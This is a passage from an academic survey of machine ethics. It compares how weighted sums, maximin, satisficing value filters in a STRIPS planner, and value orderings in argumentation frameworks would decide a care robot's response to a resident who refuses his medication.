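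Another question is whether to judge an action in hindsight. If the robot pages the nurse and she doesn't check, the note would have been better, but paging may still have been the right action. *Perspectival Act Utilitarianism* resolves a conflict between two attractive definitions of a right action in this kind of logic by offering a single theory under which people can assess an action from different perspectives.

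Shea-Blymyer and Abbas use dominance act utilitarianism to check the obligations of self-driving cars. They translated part of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of driving rules that Intel proposed, into the logic and found that the rules would allow a car to facilitate an accident. They also wrote an algorithm that determines whether a car's controller has a given obligation. They use logic partly because it is hard to say in general terms how adjusting a weight will change a system's behaviour. The robot, for example, switched from sending a full record to promising silence after a small change to the weight of privacy.

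But some obligations seem to depend on probabilities. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2021), in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility*, give an example inspired by the film *The Verdict*. A patient needs urgent surgery, and the anaesthetic is deadly unless he has fasted for at least eight hours. He ate a full meal an hour before he arrived, but a mistake in his chart leads the anaesthetist to believe he has fasted. She gives him the anaesthetic and he dies. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen hold that she caused his death but is not to blame for it, and that she was justified in thinking she ought to give the anaesthetic.

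Dominance cannot account for that obligation if she does not know for certain that he has fasted. Giving the anaesthetic is better if he has fasted and worse if he has eaten, so giving it does not dominate withholding it. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen therefore add a kind of obligation based on which actions maximize expected utility given the agent's own beliefs. By this standard, a robot whose model leaves out a doctor's instruction to stop the medicine may be doing what it ought to do when it presses the resident to take it, though the designer who left out the instruction is harder to excuse.

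### Learning the weights from behaviour

A designer who doesn't want to choose the weights could try to infer them from what people do. *Learning the value systems of agents with preference-based and inverse reinforcement learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to do this for sequences of decisions. It starts from the Markov decision process, a transition system in which each transition has a probability and brings the agent a reward.

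The reward is usually a single number. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues use a multi-objective reward, which is a list of numbers, one for each value. An agent's value system is a set of weights that combines these numbers into a total. Two agents can agree about how private or safe an action is and still choose differently because they weight privacy and safety differently.

The designer supplies the names of the values, and the program has to learn two things. One is the grounding of each value, which is a measure of how well states and actions satisfy it. The other is each agent's weights. There are two kinds of data to learn from:

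- Demonstrations are sequences of states and actions. Inverse reinforcement learning assumes that the demonstrator is acting optimally and looks for a reward that would make the observed behaviour optimal.
- Comparisons are pairs of sequences in which someone prefers one to the other. Preference-based reinforcement learning looks for a reward that agrees with these preferences.

Neither kind of data identifies the weights by itself, because many different rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, a man who always takes his medicine when the nurse is present may care about his health or may want to avoid an argument. A method therefore needs some extra principle for choosing among the possible rewards.

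Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues evaluate their method on two simulations. In one, which involves firefighters, the main difficulty is learning what the values mean. In the other, drivers choose routes through a road network modelled on Shanghai's, and the values correlate, which makes their weights hard to learn. If the quickest road is usually also the most comfortable, a driver who takes it reveals little about which of the two matters more to her. The simulations don't show whether the method would recover the values of real people, who don't always act optimally.

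Because the reward components are separate, a person could look at the weights and object that privacy counts for too little. This is an advantage over many systems that learn from human behaviour, whose rewards nobody can connect to particular values. However, the total reward is still a weighted sum, and it has the limits of that form even when the weights are learned.

### What a weighted sum cannot choose

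Option C is to tell one professional one fact, which many people would consider a reasonable compromise. It comes third with equal weights, and no choice of weights would make it come first.

Let s, a and p be the weights of safety, autonomy and privacy. None of them is negative, and at least one is above zero. C has a higher total than A only if

0.5s + 0.5a + 0.5p > 0.8s + 0.9a + 0.3p, which simplifies to 0.2p > 0.3s + 0.4a.

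C has a higher total than D only if

0.5s + 0.5a + 0.5p > 0.1s + 0.9a + 0.9p, which simplifies to s > a + p.

Since a is not negative, C beats A only if p is greater than 1.5s, which means privacy must have more weight than safety. But C beats D only if s is greater than p, so C cannot beat both. It cannot tie for first place either, because replacing each > with ≥ leaves only the case where all three weights are zero.

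No other option beats C on every value, since A is worse for privacy, D is worse for safety, and B is worse for both autonomy and privacy. But a mix of A and D does. If the robot chose A with probability 0.6 and D with probability 0.4, the average scores would be 0.52 for safety, 0.90 for autonomy and 0.54 for privacy, all above C's 0.5. Whatever the weights are, the total for this mix lies between the totals for A and D, so at least one of them does at least as well as the mix and therefore better than C.

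This is true of weighted sums in general. An option can come first, or tie for first, under some set of non-negative weights if and only if no mix of the other options beats it on every value. Each option can be plotted as a point, with one axis for each value. A weighted sum can only pick points that touch a sheet stretched tightly over the outermost points, and C lies beneath the sheet.

A defender of weighted sums could argue that C should be rejected because the robot could choose between A and D at random. If the resident refused his medicine every day for a year, this would give him better average scores than C. But each morning he would get either A or D, so either strangers would receive his full medical record or the robot would promise to keep quiet about a danger to his life. A better average is of little use to him if he wants above all to avoid very low scores.

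The limit also affects learning. If the resident consistently chose C, a program fitting fixed weights to these scores would find none that explained his choice. It would have to treat the choice as a mistake or change the scores, for example by rating telling the nurse as more private than he thought it was.

C can have the highest sum if the weights are not fixed. Zurek and Mokkas allow the weight of a value to depend on how much of it a person already has, so a designer can penalize low scores heavily. If the designer replaces each score x with −1/x² before adding, the totals are −12.0 for C, −13.9 for A, −51.2 for B and −102.5 for D, which puts C first. The designer would have to justify this formula, and one that penalizes low scores less heavily, such as −1/x, still puts A first.

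### Maximin

As the penalty for low scores grows steeper, the rule approaches maximin, which considers only each option's worst score and chooses the option whose worst score is highest. The worst scores are 0.5 for C, 0.3 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.1 for D, so the robot chooses C and tells the nurse only that the man missed a dose. The program remains consequentialist because it still judges every option by its outcome and takes the best one, but a high score on one value can no longer compensate for a low score on another.

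A designer who uses maximin has to specify what the minimum is taken over. The robot takes it over values, while Berreby and colleagues take it over consequences. They call this the principle of least bad consequence and recommend it for decisions under uncertainty in which the agent assumes bad luck. In the helpfulness version of their medical example, the principle permits only Alpha, because Alpha's worst consequence is 20 deaths and the other treatments cause 25 and 30. A rule that sums the consequences permits only Gamma on the same data.

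The minimum can also be taken over people, as in the philosophy of John Rawls, who gave priority to the worst-off. In *Ethics for Robots*, Leben (2019) contrasts Rawlsian algorithms based on maximin with utilitarian ones, in examples that include self-driving cars and home care machines. Berreby and colleagues instead classify their version as consequentialist. The disagreement is mostly about labels, because utilitarianism is only one kind of consequentialism, defined by its use of the sum.

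One weakness of maximin is that it needs levels to be comparable across values, although, unlike a sum, it doesn't need equal steps on the scale to stand for equal amounts of a value. If the designer replaced every privacy score with its square root, the options would keep the same order on privacy, but A's score would rise from 0.3 to about 0.55. A's worst score would then be higher than C's, and the robot would send the full record.

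The rule also ignores all but each option's lowest score. It would rank C above an option with 0.49 for safety and 0.99 for both autonomy and privacy, although that option's safety score is only 0.01 lower than C's and its other two scores are nearly twice as high.

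## Encoding consequentialism as the exclusion of unacceptable outcomes

A consequentialist program can set a minimum for each value, reject every outcome that falls below any of the minimums, and accept whatever is left, instead of looking for the best outcome. If the care robot's designer sets the minimum at 0.4 for safety, autonomy and privacy, option A fails on privacy, B fails on autonomy and privacy, and D fails on safety. Only C passes, so the robot tells the nurse that the resident missed a dose, which it would not do under any weighted sum of the same scores.

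Wyner and colleagues' 2024 planner uses minimums of this kind. They describe its ethics as satisficing (consequences need only be good enough), pluralistic (several values are kept separate), act-based (each act is judged on its own) and preferential (each agent seeks to fulfil its own value preferences). Two agents can therefore judge the same facts differently without either being mistaken.

This also means that an agent with very low standards will find almost anything acceptable. Wyner and colleagues acknowledge this and say they want to define which actions are acceptable given an agent's values, not to propose a machine that finds the best moral position.

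### The value filter

The model scores propositions, which are single statements about the world, such as "the nurse knows that he missed a dose". For each agent, the designer supplies two functions that use the same ordered scale:

- *AgentValueToWeight* gives the weight of each value. A higher weight means that the value is more important to the agent.
- *AgentValuePropWeight* gives the weight of each proposition under each value.

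A proposition passes the agent's filter unless its weight under some value is less than that value's own weight. The weight of a value is therefore also a minimum. Wyner and colleagues give the example of coffee. Someone who cares little about taste will drink both good and bad coffee, while someone with high standards will drink only good coffee.

Their worked example has one agent, four propositions and two values, P and Q, which could be privacy and law enforcement. P has a weight of 2 and Q has a weight of 1.

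| | Weight under P (minimum 2) | Weight under Q (minimum 1) | Passes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| p1 | 1 | 2 | no |
| p2 | 2 | 2 | yes |
| p3 | 2 | 3 | yes |
| p4 | 3 | 1 | yes |

p1 fails because of P, and its surplus on Q cannot make up for that. (The paper's prose describes Q as the more demanding value, but its numbers and its program code both make it P. With the minimums swapped, p1 would pass and p4 would fail.)

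A weight can also be "?", which means that the value is not relevant or that the agent has no definite assessment. Any comparison with "?" counts as false, so a proposition with this weight can't fall short. This makes sense for "the kettle is on", which has nothing to do with privacy. But if nobody has worked out how a live camera affects privacy and the designer enters "?", the camera can't fall short on privacy, however strict the resident is about it.

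The model also can't separate a value's importance from its minimum, because it uses one number for both. The resident might think that privacy matters less than safety and still want strict limits on who sees his medical record, but giving privacy a lower weight allows more disclosures.

The filter also checks propositions one at a time. "The pharmacist knows which drug he takes" and "the neighbour knows that he sees a cardiologist" might each pass on privacy, but if everyone on his street knows one such fact, he has very little privacy left. The designer could add a combined proposition with a lower weight, but the number of combinations grows quickly, as it does in GVR. Weights on single facts do make it easy to see which fact made a state unacceptable, and Wyner and colleagues consider this an advantage over the labels in AATS+V. Zurek and Stachura-Zurek use similar minimums to encode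 virtues.

### A planner that adds only acceptable facts

STRIPS (Stanford Research Institute Problem Solver) dates from 1971 and represents a state as the set of propositions that are true in it. Each action has four lists: what must be true beforehand, what must be false beforehand, what the action makes true and what it makes false. The goal lists which propositions must be true at the end and which must be false. Anything an action doesn't change stays as it was, a property called inertia.

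Wyner and colleagues add two restrictions. Every proposition that the goal requires to be true must pass the agent's filter, and so must every proposition that an action makes true.

In their example, p1 and p2 are true at the start and the goal is p4. There are three actions, and Wyner and colleagues then add a fourth, O3′, to test the filter:

| Action | Requires | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
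| O1 | p1, p2 | p3 | p1 |
| O2 | p2 | p3 | nothing |
| O3 | p3 | p4 | nothing |
| O3′ | p3 | p1, p4 | nothing |

Two acceptable plans lead to p4. Doing O1 and then O3 ends with p2, p3 and p4 true. Doing O2 and then O3 ends with all four propositions true, because neither action removes p1. Wyner and colleagues call this result "subideal", but the filter permits the plan because neither action makes p1 true. The agent can't use O3′, because it does make p1 true.

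If the agent does O2 first, p1 is still true, so the filter permits O3 and excludes O3′ even though they lead to the same state. The rule therefore depends on what an action brings about as well as on the resulting state. This resembles the distinction between doing harm and allowing it, which many consequentialists think has no moral importance in itself.

Wyner and colleagues implemented the model in Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. When they ask for ethical plans from the starting state, the program returns two, and adding O3′ produces no more. This confirms that the definitions work as intended on four propositions, but it is little evidence of whether they would work for a home with thousands of facts.

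### Harms that were already there

The filter stops the robot from making unacceptable propositions true, but gives it no reason to change those that are already true. Suppose the robot's goal is a clean kitchen, and the proposition "nobody knows that he missed his dose" is already true and unacceptable on safety grounds. Cleaning the kitchen doesn't make that proposition true, so the robot may clean without telling anyone about the missed dose.

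Wyner and colleagues therefore offer a stricter rule. If an action requires an unacceptable proposition to be true beforehand, the action must also make it false. O1 satisfies this rule because it requires p1 and makes it false, but it would violate the rule if it left p1 true. For example, if somebody has left the resident's medical file open in the hallway, a robot that reads his prescription from it would have to close the file afterwards.

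However, a robot that rolls past the open file to water the plants would not have to close it, because watering plants doesn't require an open file. Similarly, O2 and O3 satisfy the stricter rule because neither requires p1, so the plan that leaves p1 in place is still acceptable. Wyner and colleagues acknowledge that their rule may clean up only part of the state.

A more direct remedy, already available in STRIPS, is to list p1 among the propositions that the goal requires to be false. Only the plan that starts with O1 would then succeed. Wyner and colleagues let the modeller decide whether a goal should describe the agent's ideal or something less. They call ignoring undesired propositions the "liberal" option and removing all of them the "totalitarian" one. The totalitarian option can prevent the agent from acting at all. If the resident has an incurable illness and that fact fails on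 safety, no plan can reach the goal, so the robot can't even bring him a glass of water.

### Settling for less than the best

Wyner and colleagues leave the choice between acceptable plans to future work. Their agent may therefore take the plan that keeps p1, even though the other plan is just as short and removes p1. Philosophers have argued about this feature of satisficing for decades.

The case for satisficing is that maximizing requires too much of people. As Turri points out, giving fifty percent of your income to relief work seems obviously better than giving five percent, but most people don't think morality requires you to give fifty.

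Bradley (2006), in *Against Satisficing Consequentialism*, objects that every version of the view he formulates permits people to bring about a worse outcome to prevent a better one. Suppose the resident changes his mind and reaches for his pills. If the robot does nothing, he will take them in private, with a score of 0.9 on every value. If it calls the nurse, he will be annoyed and put the pills down, and the scores will be 0.5, as for C. Both outcomes score above 0.4, so a filter on outcomes permits the call, though it is hard to see what could justify it.

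The objection applies to only some of what the filter does. Tucker (2017) distinguishes a satisficer, who has enough and doesn't care about getting more, from a "motivated submaximizer", who wants more but has a reason to turn it down, for example because the better option violates someone's rights. A robot that rejects A to protect the resident's privacy is like a motivated submaximizer, but a robot that calls the nurse while the resident is reaching for his pills has no such reason.

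One way to defend satisficing is to treat the minimum as a necessary condition, not a sufficient one. *You Can't Get Away With Murder That Easily*, a reply to the philosopher Tim Mulgan, uses this defence against a proposed counterexample, arguing that meeting the stated condition does not show that an outcome is good enough. For the planner, this would mean that a plan could pass its test and still be wrong. That avoids Bradley's objection, but the designer would then need a further test, which the model doesn't have.

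In *Willpower Satisficing*, Chappell limits how much willpower morality can demand of a person. An act is permissible if it does at least as much good as any alternative that takes no more willpower than the limit, which is either a fixed ceiling or the willpower the act itself takes, whichever is higher. Chappell measures willpower rather than cost because two demands can cost the same and differ in difficulty. Donating a large part of your savings takes willpower. If you set up the same donation while sleepwalking, leaving it in place may take much less, although you lose as much money. On this view, it is wrong to prevent a better outcome for no reason, because letting it happen would have taken no more willpower.

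An obvious worry is that a vicious person might need enormous willpower not to kill someone. Chappell wants the ceiling to rise for people who care too little about others, but critics still argue that such theories will permit murder in some cases.

Surprisingly, the proposal requires a care robot to do the most good it can. A program needs no willpower to choose one option over another, so every option falls under the ceiling. Chappell lets people do less than the best because the best can be too much to ask of them, and this reason doesn't apply to a machine.

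The effort of searching for a better plan might also be a reason for a machine to settle for an acceptable one. Tenenbaum's *Acting and satisficing* is about rational choice rather than morality, but one of its examples applies here. A woman selling her house may reasonably accept $150,000 even if she could probably get more by waiting, because waiting would make her anxious. But if a buyer writes down two offers, $150,000 and $160,000, it would be irrational for her to take the lower one. A planner that stops at the first acceptable plan to save time is like the woman who doesn't want to wait. The Prolog program finds both plans, so an agent that then picks the one that keeps p1 is like someone who takes the lower of two written offers.

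The simplest repair is to filter first and then maximize among the plans that pass. Chappell argues in *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good* that the core insights of maximizing and satisficing views don't conflict, so combining them is less of a compromise than it sounds. Under this rule, the robot would let the resident take his pills undisturbed. Its choice among A to D would still depend heavily on the minimums. At 0.4 only C passes, but at 0.3 both A and C pass, and the robot would choose A, which has the higher total with equal weights.

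### Several people with different standards

The care robot affects the resident, his family and the nurse, who may have different standards. Wyner and colleagues suggest that two agents can cooperate if both find every proposition acceptable in each state they pass through, including the last. *Value-Based Reasoning in ASPIC+* applies the filter to ASPIC+, a framework for building arguments from premises and rules and working out which arguments survive attack. Each agent's values filter the premises it can use, and the group accepts only the arguments that survive for every agent.

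In *A Contractualist Argumentation Framework for Moral Decision-Making*, Marcos-Vidal, Abbo and Belpaeme (2026) think that requiring unanimity is often too conservative. They describe a self-driving car that must either hit a pedestrian or swerve and scratch its paint. The pedestrian has a very strong argument for swerving and the owner has a weak one against it, yet a rule that requires agreement might support neither action. They follow the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, who holds that an act is permissible if the agent can justify it to others by principles that nobody could reasonably reject.

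Their version uses the minimums to test whether one person's concern about one value is serious enough to count, instead of whether a proposition is acceptable. The strongest concern then wins. In their example, a home assistant knows that someone has secretly smoked a cigarette and has to decide whether to tell another person, perhaps the smoker's partner. Every minimum is 2. The smoker's privacy has a weight of 3, and the partner's autonomy, which includes making informed choices, has a weight of 2. Both concerns count, but privacy is stronger, so the assistant keeps quiet. Marcos-Vidal and colleagues admit that people could manipulate their stated preferences to control which arguments win.

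### Where the goal comes from

The filter accepts p2, p3 and p4 equally, and p2 is already true at the start. The agent's goal is p4 because the designer chose it, not because of anything in the agent's values.

This gap is common in the field. Morgan and Wyner reviewed 57 articles in *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values* and found that researchers define goals less clearly than values. Some agents plan towards an explicit goal, while others only take whichever step best fits their values, so any good final result is incidental. An agent with an explicit goal can accept a worse step now for a better result later.

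The planner of Wyner and colleagues has explicit goals, but it can't pursue them through a step that creates an unacceptable fact. Suppose the robot has to unlock the front door to let the nurse in, and an unlocked door is unacceptable on safety grounds. The filter excludes unlocking the door, even if the robot would lock it again a minute later.

Morgan and Wyner also think the role of preferences is unclear. Someone who prefers apples to oranges may really care about taste, so the preference for apples depends on a more important value. They ask whether preferences should stay the same in every state, and call for further work on formalising values, goals and preferences together. In the 2024 model, the weight of a value depends only on the agent and the value. The resident's minimum for privacy stays the same even during a heart attack, when he might want strangers to read his medical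 record.

### When nothing passes

If the designer raises the minimum to 0.6 for all three values, no action is acceptable, so the robot leaves things as they are, even though the present state has a safety score of only 0.2. Doing nothing never violates the planner's filter because the filter applies only to what actions add.

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (2022) defines a moral conflict as a situation in which no plan satisfies all of an agent's values. One response is for the agent to "temporarily forget" values until a plan can satisfy the rest. There can be several minimal ways to do this, and the robot has two. It can forget privacy and send the full record (A), or forget safety and promise silence (D), but forgetting autonomy doesn't help.

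A later paper by Wyner and Zurek, *Satisfaction in Negotiation by Structured Values and Propositions*, describes the original model as rather strict. It presents a more flexible version that lets agents trade propositions associated with less important values for those associated with more important ones. To use this version here, the designer would have to decide whether safety or privacy matters more to the resident.

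## Encoding virtue as an ordering of values

Bench-Capon uses this kind of ranking to encode virtue. He proposes that a virtue or a vice is a preference between values, or between the needs behind them. If a man lets his neighbour starve so that he can enjoy a feast, his vice is preferring his own pleasure to the neighbour's life. To build a virtuous program, the designer gives it a value ordering that contains a virtuous person's preferences and no vicious ones.

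### Selfish, altruistic and sacrificial preferences

Not every unusual preference is a vice. Achilles chose a short, glorious life over a long, obscure one, and Bench-Capon observes that nobody thought the worse of him. Because people rank values according to their own tastes and aspirations, he looks for something that everyone shares, and settles on needs. He takes these from the psychologist Abraham Maslow, whose hierarchy has five levels, starting with the most basic:

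1. bodily needs, such as food, shelter and sleep;
2. safety, including security, order and freedom from fear;
3. love and belonging;
4. esteem, including achievement, independence and respect;
5. self-actualization, or fulfilling one's potential.

Bench-Capon then defines three kinds of preference by comparing a person's own needs with someone else's:

| Preference | Name | Moral status |
|---|---|---|
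| My need over your more basic need | selfish | forbidden |
| Your more basic need over my need | altruistic | required |
| Your need over my more basic need | sacrificial | permitted, beyond duty |

A person therefore has a duty to give up a feast with friends (level 3) if someone else would otherwise starve (level 1). When both needs are on the same level, it is normal to prefer one's own, although a mother may go hungry so that her children can eat. She is a more convincing example of admirable sacrifice than the table provides, since starving so that someone else can feast seems foolish. Bench-Capon accepts that sacrifice can have bad consequences and calls it a virtue only in some circumstances.

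Maslow proposed his hierarchy as a theory of what motivates people. Concluding that one person's hunger matters more than another's need for company requires an additional, moral assumption. Most people would accept that assumption for hunger, but it is less obvious that security always matters more than independence.

Bench-Capon also lists virtues that don't fit the table. Prudence is aversion to risk, and responsibility is concern for long-term consequences. Justice means punishing vice, mercy means withholding the punishment, and tolerance means delaying it. None of these is a preference for one of Maslow's levels over another, so the program has to represent them some other way.

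### Turning a ranking into a decision

A ranking of values doesn't mention actions. To connect the two, Bench-Capon uses a method of argumentation that he developed with Katie Atkinson. The program starts from an AATS+V, the transition system with a sign for each value, and generates arguments for and against each action. Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, give a template for these arguments with five parts:

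- the current circumstances (the resident has missed a dose);
- an action (telling the nurse);
- the new circumstances that would result (the nurse knows, and the resident is annoyed);
- the goal, which is the part of the new circumstances that the agent wants (the nurse knows);
- the value that achieving the goal promotes (safety).

A negative version of the template recommends an action as a way to avoid circumstances that would demote a value.

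Such an argument gives only a presumption in favour of the action, and the seventeen critical questions are ways to challenge it. Seven concern the choice of action, such as whether it has a side effect that demotes another value, whether there is another way to promote the same value, and whether it rules out something else that would promote a different value. If telling the nurse costs the resident some privacy, the program adds a counterargument based on privacy. Two others concern the facts, namely whether the circumstances are as described and what the other agents will do.

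The program then collects the arguments in a value-based argumentation framework. Bench-Capon adapted this kind of framework, in *Value-Based Argumentation Frameworks*, from a simpler one by Phan Minh Dung. In Dung's version, an attack always defeats its target, though another argument may defeat the attacker in turn. This is too strict for deciding what to do. If Sarah buys a car, she can't afford a holiday, but she can ignore that objection to the holiday if she wants the holiday more.

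Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Value-based Argumentation*, define the framework as five components:

- Ar, a finite set of arguments;
- att, a relation that specifies which arguments attack which;
- V, a set of values;
- val, a function that gives each argument its value;
- P, a set of audiences, each with its own ordering of the values.

An attack succeeds for an audience unless the audience prefers the value of the attacked argument to the value of the attacker. In symbols, a defeats b if a attacks b and it is not the case that val(b) > val(a). An attack between two arguments with the same value therefore succeeds. Statements of fact have the value "truth", which every audience ranks first, so an agent can't dismiss a fact by preferring another value.

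Finally, the program looks for a preferred extension, a set of arguments that an audience can accept together. No member defeats another, and if an outside argument defeats a member, some member defeats that outside argument. No larger set containing the extension may meet both conditions. An objection whose attack has failed can still belong to the set, but it doesn't affect the decision.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon prove that if a framework has no cycle of attacks among arguments with the same value, each audience has exactly one preferred extension, which contains at least one argument. The care robot's case has such a cycle.

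### The ant and the grasshopper

Bench-Capon tests his proposal on a scenario that Bex, Atkinson and Bench-Capon used to model the motives of characters in stories. In summer, two agents can each either play or work, and working builds up a store of food. In winter, an agent that played has to ask a worker for food and dies if the worker refuses. The worker has a surplus, which it can give away or use for a feast. In Aesop's fable, the ant works, the grasshopper plays, and the ant refuses to feed her. The biblical parable of the Prodigal Son has the same structure, but the father feeds his idle son.

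Bench-Capon and Modgil (2019) reduce the summer decision to a conflict between two arguments, one that the agent should work to avoid demoting life and one that it should play to promote pleasure. If the agent ranks life above pleasure, the attack from the argument for play fails and the agent works. Maslow's hierarchy supports this ranking because it puts food at level 1 and solitary play at level 5, or at best level 4.

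The other virtues also favour work. An agent that plays without thinking about winter is irresponsible. If it does think about winter, it is either imprudent, because it risks death, or selfish, because it expects a worker to give up a feast for its sake. However, two agents could agree to take turns having an occasional summer off. Playing would then involve none of these vices, because the agents have planned for the winter and will work in return for their summers off. Bench-Capon points out that the program can include this agreement as an extra argument, without necessarily changing the transition system.

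The winter decision is harder. If the ant considers only the present, he should give the grasshopper food, because her life is a level 1 need and his feast is a level 3 need. But the choice also depends on why she is hungry. If they had agreed to take turns, refusing would be selfish and would break a promise. If she was merely idle, refusing would punish her, which is just. He could also feed her this time and warn her that he will refuse next time, which is tolerant, or forgive her completely, which is merciful.

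Bench-Capon cites simulations in which social norms collapse when nobody punishes violations, and others in which some tolerance leads to cooperation. For this reason he considers mercy beyond duty and thinks too much of it may even be a vice. He leaves open whether justice or limited tolerance should come first. Either may be acceptable, and a community may benefit from having agents of both kinds.

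The original states can't represent these distinctions, because "it is winter and the grasshopper has no food" is the same state whether she was idle or relied on an agreement. Bench-Capon and Modgil, in *Rules are Made to be Broken*, say that the designer would have to add histories to the states, so that an agent could, for example, prefer justice to compassion only after a repeated offence. The care robot needs a history too. If it promised the resident yesterday to tell nobody, telling the nurse today would break that promise, but the program can't account for this unless its states include the promise.

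Bench-Capon and Modgil also show how much the verdict on an action depends on the values it is labelled with. If refusing to give the grasshopper food promotes the ant's pleasure and demotes her life, it is selfish. If refusing promotes justice while giving promotes mercy, the ant may refuse. If the ant enjoyed her singing all summer, the food is payment for it and refusing is unjust. A designer could therefore make the ant refuse by labelling the refusal as justice, without making him prefer his own pleasure to her life.

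One advantage of argumentation is that other agents can add arguments. A grasshopper with a gun can tell the ant that he will die unless he feeds her. He can then feed her to save his own life, even though his transition system didn't include the gun. If he wrongly thinks she is bluffing, he is foolish but not unethical. Similarly, the resident could tell the robot that his doctor told him this morning to stop taking the medicine. If the robot believed him, this argument would defeat the claim that taking the dose makes him safer. This advantage comes from argumentation rather than virtue ethics, since a consequentialist program could also accept new information from the people it deals with.

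### The robot's decision

Suppose the designer ranks safety above autonomy and autonomy above privacy. Maslow's hierarchy supports part of this order, because security is at level 2 and independence is at level 4, but Bench-Capon's version of the list doesn't mention privacy. The signs for the robot's four options produce twelve arguments, one for each sign:

| Option | Arguments for | Arguments against |
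|---|---|---|
| A: full record to monitoring service, choice left to him | safety, autonomy | privacy |
| B: call family, stream camera until he takes it | safety | autonomy, privacy |
| C: tell nurse only that he missed a dose | safety | autonomy, privacy |
| D: promise silence | autonomy, privacy | safety |

Each argument against an option attacks the arguments for that option. Arguments for different options attack each other, because the robot can choose only one.

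The safety argument against D defeats both arguments for it, since safety ranks above autonomy and privacy. The objections to A, B and C are based on lower values, so they can't defeat the safety arguments for those options. But these three safety arguments also attack each other, and the attacks succeed because the arguments have the same value. The result is three preferred extensions, one supporting each of A, B and C. A's additional argument from autonomy doesn't change this, because its attacks on the safety arguments for B and C fail.

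The ranking therefore rules out silence but leaves the robot three options: sending the man's full record to strangers, streaming video of him to his family, or telling a nurse one fact. Atkinson and Bench-Capon count an action as justified only if every preferred extension of the framework supports it, so none of the three is justified. Swapping autonomy and privacy in this ranking makes no difference. If autonomy is ranked first instead, A and D are left, and if privacy is ranked first, only D is left, whatever the order of the other two values.

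The designer could break the tie with lexicographic choice, which compares options on the top-ranked value and uses lower values only to break ties. If the robot compares signs, A, B and C tie on safety with a plus each. Of these three, only A has a plus for autonomy, so the robot chooses A and leaves the decision to the resident.

If the robot compares degrees instead, it chooses B, which has the highest safety score, at 0.9. It calls the family and streams the camera until he takes his medicine. The comparison ends at safety, so B's scores of 0.2 for autonomy and privacy don't affect the choice. The robot would still choose B if its safety score were 0.81, because A has only 0.80. The same ranking applied to the same case can therefore lead the robot either to respect his refusal or to pressure him, depending on the method. Neither method chooses C under any ordering of the three values.

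Zurek and Stachura-Zurek object to orderings because a device that follows one may promote one value strongly while demoting another too much, as in B. Comparing signs avoids B here only because A is available. If the monitoring service were offline, B and C would have the same sign on every value, and the robot would have no reason to prefer telling the nurse to streaming the camera.

Atkinson and Bench-Capon, in *Taking the Long View*, suggest another way to distinguish between arguments that share a value. An action can achieve something at once, make it possible later or only create a risk, and some of these effects are stronger reasons than others. They leave the details to future work. For the robot, this approach might favour B over A, because B gets the medicine into the resident today and A only makes it easier for someone to help him later.

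### What makes an order acceptable

In the insulin case that Atkinson and Bench-Capon analyse in *Addressing Moral Problems Through Practical Reasoning*, Hal and Carla are both diabetic. Hal has lost his insulin and will die unless he takes Carla's from her house without permission. He may or may not be able to pay her back, and she may or may not be able to buy more. The values are life and freedom, and losing all one's money demotes freedom. Atkinson and Bench-Capon consider five orders that Hal could have, all of which rank each person's life above that person's freedom:

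| Order | Hal's ranking, from highest to lowest | Status of an action it justifies |
|---|---|---|
| Morally correct | both lives equally, both freedoms equally | obligatory |
| Self-interested | his life, her life, his freedom, her freedom | excusable |
| Selfish | his life, his freedom, her life, her freedom | in his interest; impermissible if no other order justifies it |
| Noble | her life, his life, her freedom, his freedom | praiseworthy |
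| Sacrificial | her life, her freedom, his life, his freedom | beyond duty |

If Hal has money and Carla has none, every order except the selfish one requires him to pay for any insulin he takes. The selfish order has him keep his money and let her die. If both have money, the morally correct order allows either of them to pay for the replacement.

If neither has money, taking the insulin saves Hal and kills Carla, and the morally correct order rules it out. This follows from the rule that an attack between equal values succeeds, not from any preference for Carla, since one of them dies either way. Hal can't know whether Carla has money, so Atkinson and Bench-Capon call it excusable for him to take the insulin. The sacrificial order can also go badly wrong, because if Hal has no money but Carla can afford more insulin, it has him die to save her the expense of replacing it.

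These distinctions help only when an agent's own interests compete with someone else's. The care robot has no interests of its own, and the safety, autonomy and privacy at stake are all the resident's. None of the six possible orders of these values is selfish, so the test can't determine which value should come first.

Bench-Capon and Modgil would look to society for an ordering of values. Judges must often choose between values, and a program can search for the order that best explains their decisions. Stories are another source, and Bex and Bench-Capon (2014), in *Understanding narratives with argumentation*, treat them as arguments for an ordering of values. But stories can conflict, as Aesop's fable and the parable do about feeding the idle, and courts sometimes abandon precedents as values change. Several orders may also fit the same decisions. Bench-Capon and Modgil warn that giving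 every agent the same order would impose the designer's view of morality, and they think some diversity may be useful.

Working out which orders would lead to a given decision can be hard. The number of strict orders grows from six for three values to more than 3.6 million for ten. Deciding whether any order would make an argument acceptable is NP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case.

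A single ordering of values may also be too rigid. A program that ranked safety above autonomy would get the MedEthEx antibiotic case wrong, because it would try to change the patient's mind. *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018) describes a program that instead derives a principle from cases and uses it to rank actions rather than values. The principle specifies how much better one action must do than another on each duty to be preferred, so a small gain in safety need not outweigh a large loss of autonomy.

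Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) want to adapt a robot's character to the place where it works, because ethical requirements vary even within a region. A robot in a hospice could then have a different ordering of values from one in a rehabilitation ward, though someone would still have to choose both orderings.

Some moral limits may not belong in an ordering of values. If respect for morality is one value among others, an agent can ignore it by preferring money. In *Taking the Long View*, Atkinson and Bench-Capon suggest representing such limits as undercutters, which are arguments that block the step from "this promotes a value" to "do this" and that no preference can override. A ban on streaming video without consent would exclude B under every ordering. They doubt, however, that moral limits should always be immune to preferences.

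### A trait of character or only a preference?

A ranking of values leaves out much of what makes up a virtue, which also governs what a person notices and feels. Atkinson and Bench-Capon designed value-based argumentation for subjective preferences in general, and one of their examples is preferring vanilla ice cream to chocolate. The formalism does not distinguish that preference from honesty, so a ranking represents a virtue only because the designer judges that a virtuous person would rank the values that way.

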